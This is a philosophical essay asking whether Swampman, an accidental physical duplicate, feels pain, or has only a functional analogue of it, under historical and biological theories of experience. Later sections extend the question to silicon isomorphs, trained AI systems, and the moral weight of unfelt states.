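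Feeling could also stop without any inner change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some historical accounts of function count only recent selection, which avoids the conclusion that an emu's tiny wings are still for flying. Suppose medicine became so good that for thousands of years nobody's chance of having children depended on noticing a burn. On such an account, the states that burns cause could lose their function of indicating damage. A strong representationalist who accepted the account would have to say that people would gradually stop feeling burns, even though their nerves worked as well as ever and they still screamed when burned.

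Tye's 1998 proposal lets a creature without ancestors represent its surroundings when it functions well in them, so it doesn't have to wait for descendants. Peters objects with another story about C1, in which R occurs when a harmless, slithery creature is near, and R makes her run away. Running away wastes energy, so R doesn't help her to function well, and Peters concludes that on Tye's view R has no content and isn't an experience. Then the slithery creatures catch a disease that would kill her. Running away now helps her, so R acquires content, and if it meets the other conditions it becomes an experience. C1 runs away just as she did before and nothing has changed inside her, but whether she is conscious would apparently depend on whether the creatures have the disease.

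Peters points out that if R always kept C1 away from the creatures, her life would go exactly as it would have gone if they had stayed healthy. This counts against the reply that the disease changes R's effects because running away now saves her life. Tye has a better reply. He asks whether the organism as a whole is functioning well in its environment, and C1 could waste some energy running from harmless neighbours and still thrive. In that case R could represent them before they fell ill, and the disease would not make it start doing so. This reply works only if she wastes little energy. If running away used up so much that she was starving, whether she was functioning well might depend on whether escaping was worth the energy, and Peters's objection would apply again.

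On Lalor's own theory, a state acquires content once feedback from the world helps to keep it going, so Swampman would have states with content even sooner. If he appeared facing a tree, his eyes would make a few quick movements, the edges of the trunk would come into focus, and he would have states that represent edges. Millikan and Neander think he could never have such states. Lalor compares him to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt. We would still say that she was really riding, even though she had never practised.

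Some contact with the world is still necessary for content. Lalor imagines Swampman jumping from planet to planet so fast that he never finishes looking at anything, and concludes that Swampman's states have no content. Lalor leaves open whether it would be like anything to be Swampman on this journey, although he has a "hunch" that it wouldn't.

If we combine Lalor's theory with strong representationalism, Swampman's painless period lasts perhaps a fraction of a second. Suppose the lightning assembles him with his hand already on the pan. His state has no content when it first makes him move, so it isn't a pain. A moment later, his arm has moved, the heat on his skin has dropped, and the same sort of state can be a pain. This is much easier to believe than a lifetime without feeling, since few people have firm views about what someone feels in a tenth of a second. But it doesn't answer Peters,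 because if the state could start the movement before it hurt, we still need to know what the hurting adds.

Randoman would have a childhood, so someone might say that he begins to have experiences once he has learned enough. Sebastián knows of no worked-out theory of this kind. Peters gives a reason to doubt that there could be a good one. We learn that a red, round thing is a tomato, but nobody learns to see it as red and round. The proposal also has an odd implication. If an ordinary newborn and the newborn Randoman were both pricked with a pin, they would cry equally loudly, but only the ordinary newborn would be in pain, because of her ancestors. Randoman would feel no pain until he had learned enough.

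### The coin and the machine

Sebastián presents defenders of these theories with a dilemma about thought. Randoman might say that he went into a shop because he thought he saw strawberries, found that they were raspberries, and bought peaches. If we can fully explain what he did without supposing that he represents anything, then we can explain what other people do in the same way. If we can't, then he represents things, whatever his history. The same dilemma arises for pain. If we can explain why Randoman runs the tap without mentioning pain, it seems that we can also explain why Davidson does without mentioning it.

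Dretske can reject the first half of the dilemma because he thinks behaviour has two kinds of cause. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), he distinguishes triggering causes, which come before an effect and which the effect regularly follows, from structuring causes, which make a trigger have the effect it does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is what somebody did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than the washing machine.

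Dretske introduced the distinction to show how beliefs help explain behaviour. Neurologists may one day be able to say exactly which events in the nerves make an arm go up. On Dretske's account, beliefs would still explain why a certain inner state raises the arm at all. During learning, the state came to control the movement because of what it indicated, and this gave the state its function and therefore its content.

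A vending machine shows how the same idea might help with pain. It releases a can for either a genuine coin or a perfect counterfeit, because it responds only to features such as size, weight and metal. Whether the coin came from the mint makes no difference to either sale. But the manufacturer designed the machine to accept discs of that size and weight because genuine coins have that size and weight, and people can spend them. So the difference between real and false money does help to explain how the machine works, and the counterfeit succeeds only because the machine was designed for genuine coins.

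On this model, the burn causes a state in Davidson's brain, which makes him run the tap, and the same happens in Swampman. But Davidson's nerves connect that kind of state with that kind of movement partly because similar states in his ancestors indicated damage and led them to limit it. A follower of Dretske would say that this history also makes Davidson's state a pain. Swampman's nerves are connected in the same way only because lightning happened to put them together like that, so on this view his state is not a pain.

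Dretske can therefore accept that being an experience makes no difference to which movements a state triggers, while holding that it helps explain why the creature has a brain in which such states trigger those movements. This is the best answer to Peters. It can also explain why we don't notice the difference when we compare the two men at the tap, because we are comparing what happens in the kitchen and not how each man came to have a body that would behave like that.

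### Whether the wiring is enough

The answer works better for beliefs than for pain. When someone learns that a green light means "go", the learning changes her own brain. Davidson's nerves grew under the control of the genes he inherited. Natural selection influenced which genes those were, because animals whose nerves were better connected for dealing with injuries left more descendants, but it did not connect his nerves itself. Selection therefore explains why the population consists of people with such nerves. It is less clear that selection is a structuring cause of what Davidson does, in the way that the electrician's work is a structuring cause of what the thermostat does.

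The order of events is also a problem. If you put a week-old coin into a ten-year-old machine, that coin can't have influenced the machine's design, though earlier coins did. Likewise, Davidson's pain today can't have influenced how his ancestors evolved. If any pains helped to give him his nerves, they were those of other people or other animals.

Ludwig's objection to Dretske's account of belief suggests that even those earlier pains didn't help. Let C be an inner state and M a movement. On Dretske's account, C represents a thing if C came to cause M because it indicated that thing. So by the time C represents anything, it already causes M. If we substitute Dretske's definition into "C causes M because it represents damage", we get "C causes M because C came to cause M because it indicated damage", which includes the fact it is meant to explain. C causes M because it used to indicate damage,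 which it could do before it represented anything.

For pain, this means that our nerves are as they are because our ancestors had states that registered injuries and made them act. C1's state did this as well as any later one, and on the historical view C1 felt nothing. The other ancestors would have passed on the same nerves even if their injuries had never hurt. If pain is instead the present activity of the nerves, this problem doesn't arise, because pain then does whatever that activity does.

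One reply is that mentioning a state's content still helps us find the real explanation. Saying that a state represents damage tells us something about its past, which is where the relevant cause lies. Ludwig finds this unconvincing, because if content does nothing more than that, we could simply mention the earlier indication. The reply is even weaker for pain, because "I ran the tap because it hurt" would be an indirect way of saying something about animals that lived long ago, and most people who say it have no such animals in mind.

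Ludwig's other structural objection is that a belief isn't tied to any fixed behaviour. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may insult him back, hit him, plot against him or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Pain is more closely tied to a few movements, such as guarding the wound, but people in pain also telephone a pharmacist, or keep hold of a hot dish because their dinner is in it. Ancestors who lived before telephones can't have passed on a connection between burns and telephoning. Dretske could say that selection favoured pain for a more general role, perhaps making an animal look for whatever brings relief. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could give beliefs such a flexible role. Natural selection may be more likely to have given pain one, since it had far more time, but the explanation would still have to depend on what the ancestral states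 indicated, not on how they felt.

Ludwig also asks us to suppose we became convinced that someone, perhaps ourselves, had existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what that person did by their reasons, so such explanations don't seem to be about the person's distant past. Ludwig admits that this is an intuition and doesn't rest his case on it, and Dretske would presumably reject it. But it is very hard to reject in one's own case. If you burned your hand in the sixth minute and ran to the tap, you would be sure you ran because of the pain, and nothing you learned about your origins would seem relevant.

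Dretske's answer to Peters also fits badly with the analogue reply. If part of what pain does is explain why we have the nerves we do, then Swampman's analogue doesn't do everything pain does, because it doesn't explain why he has his. A defender may say that Swampman needs a body that responds to burns, not an explanation of how he got it. But the same is true of Davidson when he burns his hand. If the explanation doesn't count, then the analogue does everything else that pain does, and Davidson would have run the tap in just the same way if his hand had never hurt.

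## Equivalents made of different material

Swampman differs from Davidson only in his past. A robot whose silicon circuits have the same organisation as Davidson's nerves would also differ in material. It would pick up the hot pan, drop it, swear and hold its hand under the tap. Some people who are sure that Swampman's hand hurts will still give the analogue reply about the robot, appealing to biology instead of history. They will say that it has only something that works like pain, because real pain needs living tissue.

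The robot is a functional isomorph of Davidson, meaning its states have the same pattern of causes and effects as his but are made of different material. Swampman is made of the same material as Davidson, so an argument that the robot feels nothing may not apply to Swampman.

### Material and history

In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad (2024) calls the idea behind the robot's case the biological requirement, the claim that, at least in our world, nothing has experiences unless it has biological states. He doesn't defend the requirement, but he argues that it is the claim about biology that matters most to whether machines could have experiences. One can accept it without thinking that a pain is a brain state. A dualist, who thinks experiences aren't physical, could hold that, under the laws of nature, only biological states produce them.

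Saad cites Dretske's theory as explaining perception in terms of evolution, and adds in a note that non-biological systems can evolve too. So requiring a history of selection is different from requiring biological material, and a duplicate could differ from us in both history and material.

| | Has a history of selection | Has no history of selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Same material as us** | Davidson. He has experiences on all these theories. | Swampman. He has none on Dretske's theory, but he has them if biological material is enough. |
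| **Different material** | A silicon creature with evolved ancestors. It has no experiences if they require biology, but it could have them on Dretske's theory. | A silicon copy of Davidson's organisation, formed by lightning. It has no experiences on either kind of theory. |

Someone who thinks the right causal organisation is enough for experiences will grant them to all four. At the other extreme, someone who thought experiences required both neurons and the right ancestors would grant them only to Davidson.

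Swampman's place in the table depends on what "biological" means. If a cell has to descend from other cells to be a neuron, his head contains only neuron-like objects, and the biological requirement might exclude him too. But people who think biology matters usually have chemistry or metabolism in mind, and Swampman has both.

### The Martian's feet

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, defended a theory of pain that he had designed three years earlier to count two imaginary characters as being in pain. The first is a Martian who dislikes pain as much as we do and tries to stop whatever is causing it, but who has a hydraulic mind. When he is in pain, small cavities in his feet inflate. The second is a human madman. His brain goes into the same state as anyone else's when they are in pain, but the state makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he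 has no wish to prevent it.

"Pain" could name a causal role or the state that fills it. If it names the role, anyone in a state that plays that role is in pain, which includes the Martian but leaves out the madman. If it names the state that fills the role in us, perhaps the firing of certain nerve fibres, then the madman is in pain and the Martian has only an analogue. To count both as in pain, Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in whatever state fills the role in the appropriate population, which is other Martians for the Martian and other humans for the madman. In choosing a population, Lewis gave weight to four things: whether it is us, since "pain" is our word; whether the creature belongs to it; whether the creature is typical of it; and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species.

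On this theory, Swampman is in pain whichever population we choose, because his state is the one that fills the role in humans and it fills the same role in him.

But suppose the lightning copies the madman. The copy is in the state that plays the role of pain in humans, but the state doesn't play that role in him. If humans must have human parents, he also isn't human. The considerations Lewis used to choose a population now conflict, and whether the copy is in pain may depend on his ancestry. I doubt many people would expect the copy to feel any different from the madman. If he doesn't, it is odd for either man's pain to depend on how other people's brains work.

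Lewis wrote that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels. He therefore thought it made no sense to accept that the Martian has pain in Lewis's sense and still ask whether it hurts. By the same reasoning, someone who says that the Martian has only an analogue of pain is also saying that the Martian's state doesn't hurt.

In the postscript, Lewis answers the complaint that such theories leave out a kind of information. Nobody can learn what Vegemite tastes like from a lecture, however much physiology it covers. Lewis says this is because knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities, such as recognising the taste next time, imagining it and predicting whether you would want more. The Martian presumably has such abilities for his own pains. Critics will reply that he could have all these abilities and feel nothing, and neither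 side has a further argument about the Martian.

### Commander Data

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) thinks that this deadlock is itself the problem. His example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. As Block describes him, Data shares with us only the organisation that common sense knows about. He groans when injured, for example, but he needn't conform to the finer laws that psychologists have discovered. The mechanisms that produce this behaviour share nothing with our brains that a toaster doesn't. Block says Data has "functional analogs" of our conscious states, and he calls a state "ersatz" if it functions like pain but lacks what is essential to pain.

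Data's resemblance to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but Block says that learning about an android's mechanisms could cancel a reason of this kind. Suppose the state that works like pain in an android were physically the same as the state that regulates the pituitary gland in us. We don't feel our brains regulating that gland, so we would have less reason to think that the android felt anything. We can't learn anything like this about Data, because his mechanisms are unlike all of ours, conscious or unconscious. Block thinks this difference doesn't justify believing that Data isn't conscious. Block concludes that we can't yet describe the evidence that would settle the matter, though we may be able to one day. Any science of consciousness has to start from creatures like us, and we could extend it to Data only if we already knew whether he is conscious. Block adds that the octopus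 raises a more complicated version of the problem.

This doesn't support the analogue reply's claim that Data *lacks* experiences. It supports the same claim about Swampman even less, because he would have whatever physical basis scientists found for pain in us. Anyone who doubts that he feels pain must therefore appeal to his history.

Block considers the objection that Data's behaviour must have the same causes as ours, since otherwise our feelings would make no difference to what we do. He answers with two computers that perform the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using a fluid. The fluid helps cause the hydraulic computer's output, even though the electrical computer produces the same output without any fluid. In the same way, pain could make Davidson run the tap while something else makes Data run it.

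This comparison is a good answer to the puzzle about what experiences cause, but only for the biological version of the reply. Swampman isn't like the electrical machine, because he has all the fluid that Davidson has, so he is in pain if pain corresponds to the fluid. If pain isn't part of the present mechanism, the comparison gives it no causal role.

Block also explains why people might tolerate analogues of thought more readily than analogues of feeling. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if human thinking and Martian thinking used very different mechanisms, each would have its own science, and "thought" would be a superficial label covering both. Block is willing to accept this for thought. But if Data and Davidson both feel pain, they have something in common whatever we call it, and Block thinks the likeness needs a scientific explanation.

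### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to break the deadlock with a thought experiment. Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences. Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. Specifying an organisation means listing a system's parts, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs and produce outputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, which for a brain probably means describing single neurons. Data matches us only in broad outline, so the principle doesn't directly apply to him. Chalmers grants that we can conceive of a system with our organisation but no feelings, but argues that the laws of nature probably rule one out.

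Suppose that a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, feels nothing. We can imagine a long series of beings between Chalmers and Robot. The first has one silicon chip in place of a neuron, and the chip responds to signals exactly as the neuron did. The next has two chips, and so on until no neurons remain. They all behave alike, so we can ask what happens to experience along the way.

If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip could eliminate a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a break like that.

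The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, a being halfway along the series, at a noisy basketball game. Where Chalmers would see bright red shirts and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees pale pink and feels only the mildest twinge. Yet Joe says the shirts are bright red and his head is throbbing, and if judgements depend on how a system functions, he believes it too. He is conscious, rational and paying attention, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experiences haven't faded at all, in which case Robot's haven't either.

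John Searle imagined such a patient going blind and knowing it, while hearing his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons behave as they would have without the chips, and nobody supposes that the chips are having it. Some people with brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

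The argument about Joe doesn't rule out that Robot has different experiences from ours, perhaps seeing blue where we see red. Chalmers argues against this possibility with another thought experiment. If red turns into blue somewhere along the series, there must be two beings who differ in no more than a tenth of their brains but whose experiences differ noticeably, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. He imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth in someone's head as a spare, with a switch to choose between it and the original. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on her desk look red, then blue, then red again. Yet she would notice nothing, because flipping it doesn't change what the rest of her brain does. Chalmers admits that this isn't strictly impossible, but he finds it very hard to believe.

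The best reply to the argument about Joe is Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). Mogensen compares the series with a bronze statue of Aristotle that his admirers turn into gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is no longer clear whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across the brain, and the same pattern in something other than a brain would not count. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. Halfway along, there is no fact about whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, and he definitely isn't having a dull one. So Joe is never both definitely conscious and badly wrong about what he feels.

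Mogensen's reply depends on treating the pattern as a whole. If each part of the brain produced its own part of the experience, replacing the visual neurons first would leave Joe blind but still able to hear the crowd, and he would not notice his blindness. Mogensen has to say that the remaining neurons don't produce hearing by themselves, and that Joe keeps or loses all parts of the experience together.

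For people who insist that experience must end at an exact point, Mogensen imagines repeatedly writing that a man called Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, and pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter until there is no sentence, but the socks it describes never get paler. Experience could likewise stay vivid until it stopped.

So someone who accepts the biological requirement can describe Joe consistently. That doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the requirement, and it is hard to imagine that there is no fact about whether your head hurts. In the draft book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists ten features that may be essential to consciousness. One is that every experience is definitely either present or absent, and another is that whoever has an experience is in a position to know about it. People who reject Mogensen's reply usually rely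 on the first. Chalmers relies on a weaker version of the second, which is restricted to rational beings and based on observation. Schwitzgebel argues that we can't learn which features are essential by introspection or by analysing the concept of consciousness, and I think that explains why the case of Joe persuades some people and not others.

### Davidson by degrees

We can make a similar argument by varying history instead of material. Imagine a row of beings, identical cell for cell. The first is Davidson. In the second, lightning has destroyed one of Davidson's neurons and by chance left an exact copy in its place. The third has two such neurons, and so on. The last is Swampman, who formed entirely by chance. If they all burn their hands, Dretske's theory implies that the first is in pain and the last feels nothing.

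Perhaps pain disappears at one particular neuron. A defender of the historical view has an answer that wasn't available in the silicon case. A woman can become a grandmother the moment a child is born in another country, without any law of nature breaking down. If being in pain depends partly on having a certain past, it too could end abruptly without any abrupt physical change. This answer works only if we accept that feeling a throbbing pain in the hand, like being a grandmother, can depend on more than a person's present physical state.

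Mogensen's appeal to vagueness works at least as well here, since nobody thinks there is an exact amount of selection that a brain needs.

The other possibility was that the being in the middle has a mild twinge and believes he is in agony. The two arguments differ here, because Chalmers needs judgements to stay the same along the series, while on a theory like Millikan's, beliefs depend on history just as much as pains would. As chance copies replace Davidson's neurons, he would lose the belief that his hand hurts along with the pain, so there might be no one left who holds a mistaken belief.

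Dretske can't give that answer in every case, because on his theory experiences depend on evolution but thoughts depend on learning. We can therefore imagine a row of adults who have identical brains and learned the word "pain" in the same way, but whose ancestors went through less and less natural selection. The last is someone like Randoman, whose genes came from a random number generator. They all sincerely believe that their burnt hands hurt. If the feeling fades along the row, the people in the middle are as wrong about themselves as Joe.

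The version with the switch is more troubling. Suppose that lightning produces an exact copy of a circuit in Davidson's brain that he needs for feeling pain, and a surgeon installs it as a spare. If the copy lacks the history required for pain, switching to it should stop the pain and switching back should restore it, even though Davidson complains of a steady ache throughout. Unlike the circuits in Chalmers's story, one of which was made of silicon, these two are identical atom for atom. If the surgeon forgot which was which, she could not find out by testing them.

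A defender might say the spare takes over the function of the part it replaces, as a new cell does in a growing body. That sounds right to me, but it implies that a part formed entirely by chance can help produce a pain just as well as one with the right ancestry, provided it fits into a brain with the right past. This makes it harder to explain why the past of the surrounding tissue should matter, since the spare responds only to that tissue's present signals.

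### Aliens and imitations

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) treat a creature's origin as evidence about whether it is conscious, whereas Dretske treats its history as part of what makes it conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober first consider aliens who pursue complicated goals, communicate and cooperate at least as well as we do. If such beings evolve even once in every billion galaxies, there have been at least a thousand separate groups of them in the observable universe. It would be suspiciously lucky if only we, or we and a few others, were conscious, as it would be if the Earth were at the exact centre of the universe. They conclude that we should assume such aliens are conscious unless we learn otherwise. They also mention Geoffrey Lee's suggestion that aliens might have other properties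 instead of consciousness that matter just as much.

This counts against the biological requirement if "biological" means made of the same material as life on Earth. It hardly affects Dretske's view, since the aliens evolved and their states could have functions acquired through natural selection.

If engineers build a robot to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness so that people will respond to it in a certain way, its friendly greeting is poor evidence of friendly feelings, because the engineers' purpose already explains the greeting. The same greeting from an alien would be better evidence. Nobody made Swampman to get a response from people, and he resembles Davidson in his nervous system as well as his outward behavior, so he isn't an imitation in this sense.

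Many doubts about conscious machines don't concern functional analogues. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital systems by whether they concern what a system can compute, how it does so or what it is physically made of. It also separates objections that imply digital consciousness is impossible from those that imply it is only hard to achieve, and from those that leave it open and count only against the theory that computation is enough for consciousness. Some people object, for example, that consciousness needs analogue processing, which varies continuously. If so, a digital machine isn't organised like a brain in the way that matters, and it isn't a functional isomorph of anyone.

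The analogue reply requires a machine that has the right organisation but feels nothing. Campero and colleagues mention the objection that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human would lack consciousness because of something intrinsic to carbon. They doubt that most people who stress biology mean this. Such people are more likely to think that carbon is a better building material, since it forms stronger bonds and burns to a gas. A silicon person in our atmosphere would breathe out sand, because silicon burns to a solid.

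Bekkers and Ciaunica's *Position*, from January 2026, comes much closer to the analogue reply. They distinguish felt experience from a more basic kind, which consists in undergoing the process of staying alive. They compare the basic kind to a pool and felt experience to waves on its surface. On their view, a machine has no pool because it doesn't keep itself alive. If it somehow had waves anyway, they argue, these would be so unlike anything in our lives that "we need a different word" for them. In a note, they draw on Wittgenstein's idea that words like "suffering" get their meaning from a shared biological life, and say one could just as well attribute a special kind of suffering to a rock with a smiley face painted on it.

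The new word doesn't help us decide whether the robot's hand hurts at the tap. If it does hurt, calling the state something else doesn't change that. The rock is a poor comparison because it has no states that work like pain. Bekkers and Ciaunica also say that someone under anaesthetic can undergo the loss of a toe, in their basic sense, without feeling it. So a machine's lack of experience in that sense doesn't settle whether it feels anything. On their view, Swampman would presumably count as a subject of experience from the moment he formed, because he breathes, digests and heals.

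### Training as a history

Engineers train a modern AI system on examples rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. The system is a network with a vast number of adjustable values. An algorithm called gradient descent measures how wrong each answer is and shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the network has the values it does because of how earlier versions performed. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an informal blog post, suggests that a thing means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect, and gives a language model trained by gradient descent as an example of something with such a history.

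If a theory implies that Swampman has no experiences because nothing selected his states, the same reason doesn't rule out experiences in a trained network, because training selected its states. The reason could apply to a network whose values came from a random number generator and matched the trained ones by luck. It wouldn't apply to a copy of the trained network, because the copy inherits the original's history of selection, as a clone made from Davidson's DNA would inherit his.

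Someone could object that training looks more like learning than selection. Gradient descent keeps altering a single network; it doesn't produce a population of rivals and keep the ones that leave the most offspring. This might be decisive for Dretske, who thinks that learning produces only thoughts. But he distinguished learning from selection in animals, which inherit their senses and then learn how to use them. In a network, training may shape both, so it isn't obvious whether it counts as selection or learning.

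For Dretske, a history of selection isn't enough to make a state pain. The state must also have the function of indicating an injury. A language model that produces the sentence "my hand hurts" has states that training favoured for predicting words, and it has no hand. A better candidate would be a robot whose training rewarded it for detecting heat damage and protecting its fingers. Even then, a strong representationalist would ask whether the robot's state met further conditions, such as being ready for use in further thinking. These doubts about the robot are reasonable, but they differ from the doubt about Swampman, which is that his states have no history of selection.

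So the two versions of the analogue reply can imply opposite conclusions about Swampman and the robot. If pain requires only biological material and the right present organisation, Swampman's burnt hand hurts and the robot's doesn't. If pain requires a history of selection but no particular material, the robot's hand might hurt while Swampman, who is physically identical to a man in agony, feels nothing. A follower of Dretske who finds the second result absurd could add a biological condition to the theory, but the reasons for appealing to history don't require one.

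The blog post considers a way to avoid the result about Swampman. We could count something as optimised if it has the structure we would expect optimisation to produce, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts would then have content, but so would the symbols "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happened to form them in space.

Training can also make behavior weaker evidence of experience. Suppose engineers train a robot on recordings of people burning their hands and reward it for screaming convincingly. The training gives the robot a history of selection, which Swampman lacks, but that history makes its scream very weak evidence of pain.

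## Whether the analogue matters morally

Swampman picks up the hot pan, burns his hand and screams, and a neighbour hears him through the wall. She knows about the lightning and believes Dretske's theory, so she thinks his state works like pain but he feels nothing. Does she have any reason to help him?

She has some reasons to help that don't depend on his being in pain. The burn could become infected, and he needs the hand. She might also be less certain of Dretske's theory than she thought, and then it would be reckless to ignore the screaming when she could so easily help. But if Davidson had burned himself, she would have gone round because his hand hurt. We want to know whether Swampman's state gives her that kind of reason, one that comes from how bad the state is for him.

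The analogue reply faces a dilemma. If Swampman's analogue matters as much as Davidson's pain, then being an experience isn't what makes pain bad, since a state that isn't an experience is just as bad. If the analogue matters less, or not at all, then two physically identical men have different claims to their neighbour's help because only one of them has ancestors. In that case the reply was wrong to say that Swampman loses nothing. Even if lacking pain isn't itself a loss, he has a weaker claim to help, or none, and he has no pleasures.

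### If the analogue matters just as much

Davidson's state has every present feature of Swampman's, and on Dretske's theory it also hurts. If the two states are equally bad, the hurting adds nothing to how bad Davidson's is. Treating hurting and playing the role of pain as two separate ways to be bad doesn't avoid this, because Davidson's state does both and so should be worse than Swampman's.

Suppose that switching Davidson to the spare pain circuit, which lightning made and a surgeon installed in his brain, really would stop his pain, though he would scream and struggle as much as ever. He needs an operation, the hospital has run out of anaesthetic, and the surgeon offers to make the switch. If an analogue is as bad as pain, then, strangely, he has no reason to accept. Most people would tell him to accept if they were really convinced that he wouldn't feel the operation. They would otherwise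 call the switch useless, because they would expect him to feel every cut.

Most of us think the neighbour should help Swampman as readily as she would help Davidson, but we think so because we believe Swampman's hand hurts, which is false if the analogue reply is correct.

Kammerer (2024) gives a more careful version of the claim that the two states matter equally. *Sentientism still under threat* distinguishes three claims about the moral importance of consciousness. Weak sentientism is the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes in its own right to how much a being or its states matter. Strong sentientism is the claim that only consciousness does. Kammerer argues against distinctive sentientism, the intermediate claim that conscious states matter in a way that the most similar non-conscious states don't. He compares it with sexism. Men have rights, but none that women lack, because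 if anything gives people special rights, it is being human or having a mind like a human's. Pain might likewise be bad because of a property it shares with the most similar non-conscious state.

Someone who takes this view can accept that Davidson's pain is bad and deny only that being felt makes it worse than Swampman's state. She still has to say what the shared property is. Kammerer suggests, purely as an illustration, that it might be the property of being a suitably complex mental state. But on Dretske's theory, a newly formed Swampman has no mental states. So the property would have to be something about how his brain is organised now, and it isn't obvious why that should matter if nobody feels anything.

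### An observer without feelings

Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, gives the best argument that an unfelt state could be as important as a felt one. The argument assumes reductive materialism, the view that consciousness has a complete definition in physical or functional terms, even if nobody has found it. Dretske's theory is one version of this view.

Lee imagines aliens whose minds have roughly the same organisation as ours but work quite differently inside. Suppose human consciousness turned out to consist in neurons across the brain firing in step forty times a second, which brings together information from different parts of the brain. The aliens have no neurons and bring information together in some other way, so let's assume they aren't conscious. Lee calls them quasi-conscious if the state that does the work of consciousness in them is as important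 as consciousness is in us. His argument that there could be such beings runs roughly as follows:

1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. In that case, being conscious doesn't reveal to us what consciousness is.
3. How important a complex property is depends on what it consists in, perhaps together with the physical facts about its surroundings.
4. So someone who studies consciousness from the outside is better placed to judge its importance than someone who merely has it.
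5. From the outside, some properties that do similar work in other creatures look just as important.
6. So if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to think that consciousness isn't uniquely important.

Lee supports the fifth step by describing a brilliant alien scientist who isn't conscious and thinks about minds only as a theorist. She can describe a human brain at many levels of detail. Broader descriptions apply to more creatures but give less information about each one, so it is doubtful that any single level, including the one where consciousness would appear, stands out as the most important. The aliens' inner states also explain their behavior about as well as ours explain our behavior.

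One might object that someone who has never felt anything is badly placed to judge whether consciousness matters. Lee replies that this outsider knows what consciousness is and we don't. But the philosopher John Hawthorne has raised a problem for this way of judging importance. Truth is presumably also a complex relation, between sentences and the world, and an outsider might find a slightly different relation, truth\*, just as interesting. Yet if someone tells you that your hair is on fire, you want to know whether that is true, not whether it is true\*. Lee doesn't answer this in full. He finds it hard to see how we could have special insight into importance from the inside, though someone in pain would probably claim to have it.

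Swampman suits the argument better than the aliens in one way, because the scientist would find that Swampman's brain and Davidson's are the same at every level of detail and differ only in origin. Galen Strawson has suggested that the line between beings with experiences and all others is arguably the most important one in reality, and it would be surprising if that line separated Swampman from Davidson.

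Swampman is a worse fit in another way, because he has nothing that Davidson lacks, whereas the aliens have something that we lack and that might be valuable in its own right. He is more like the lobsters in another of Lee's examples, which are only just conscious. Lee imagines people whose concept of consciousness is almost the same as ours but excludes lobsters, and he considers the view that their concept is as good as ours. By the same reasoning, a concept of pain that ignored the past would be as good as Dretske's. But the people Lee imagines would see nothing wrong with boiling a lobster alive, and we might. If neither concept is better, we still don't know how to treat the lobster, and the neighbour still doesn't know whether to go round.

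Lee argues only about how deep a difference in nature consciousness makes and sets aside its moral importance, but he does connect the two. We ordinarily think that a zombie's "pain" isn't bad, and our reason is that it is nothing like real pain. If the difference in nature turns out to be shallow, we lose that reason for treating the two differently morally. One could then conclude that Swampman's state matters as much as we thought pain did, or that pain matters as little as we thought Swampman's state did.

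Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, which Lee takes as a model, doesn't leave this choice open. Parfit argued that it matters less than we think whether you will still exist after, say, a machine destroys your body and builds a copy elsewhere. He said that psychological continuity between you and the person afterwards matters instead. Lee doesn't say what matters instead of consciousness. Parfit rejected this sort of view about consciousness because he couldn't believe that it might be an empty question whether a wriggling creature was unconscious or in great pain.

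The argument also measures importance by how much a property explains. Lee admits in a note that this wasn't what he originally had in mind, because consciousness might be important even if it caused nothing. Nobody minds a burn because of how much it explains, so this measure makes the argument a weaker guide for the neighbour.

### What introspection can tell us

Kammerer argues directly about value. He assumes that minds are material and that introspection misleads us about the nature of experiences. For example, experiences seem to us to be simple, non-physical states that we know immediately, but he thinks they have none of these features.

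He argues that we therefore have little justification for thinking that conscious states are especially important. We think so mainly because of how they seem when we introspect, and introspection misrepresents them. Our intuitions about the concept of pain are no more reliable, because we formed the concept by introspection.

If Dretske is right, introspection doesn't reveal that pain depends on the past. So the way Davidson's pain seems to him gives him no reason to think it is worse than an identical state without that past. This removes one argument for helping Davidson first, but it doesn't show that Swampman's state is bad. If the way pain seems is a poor guide to its value, that weakens the neighbour's reason to help Davidson without giving her a reason to help Swampman.

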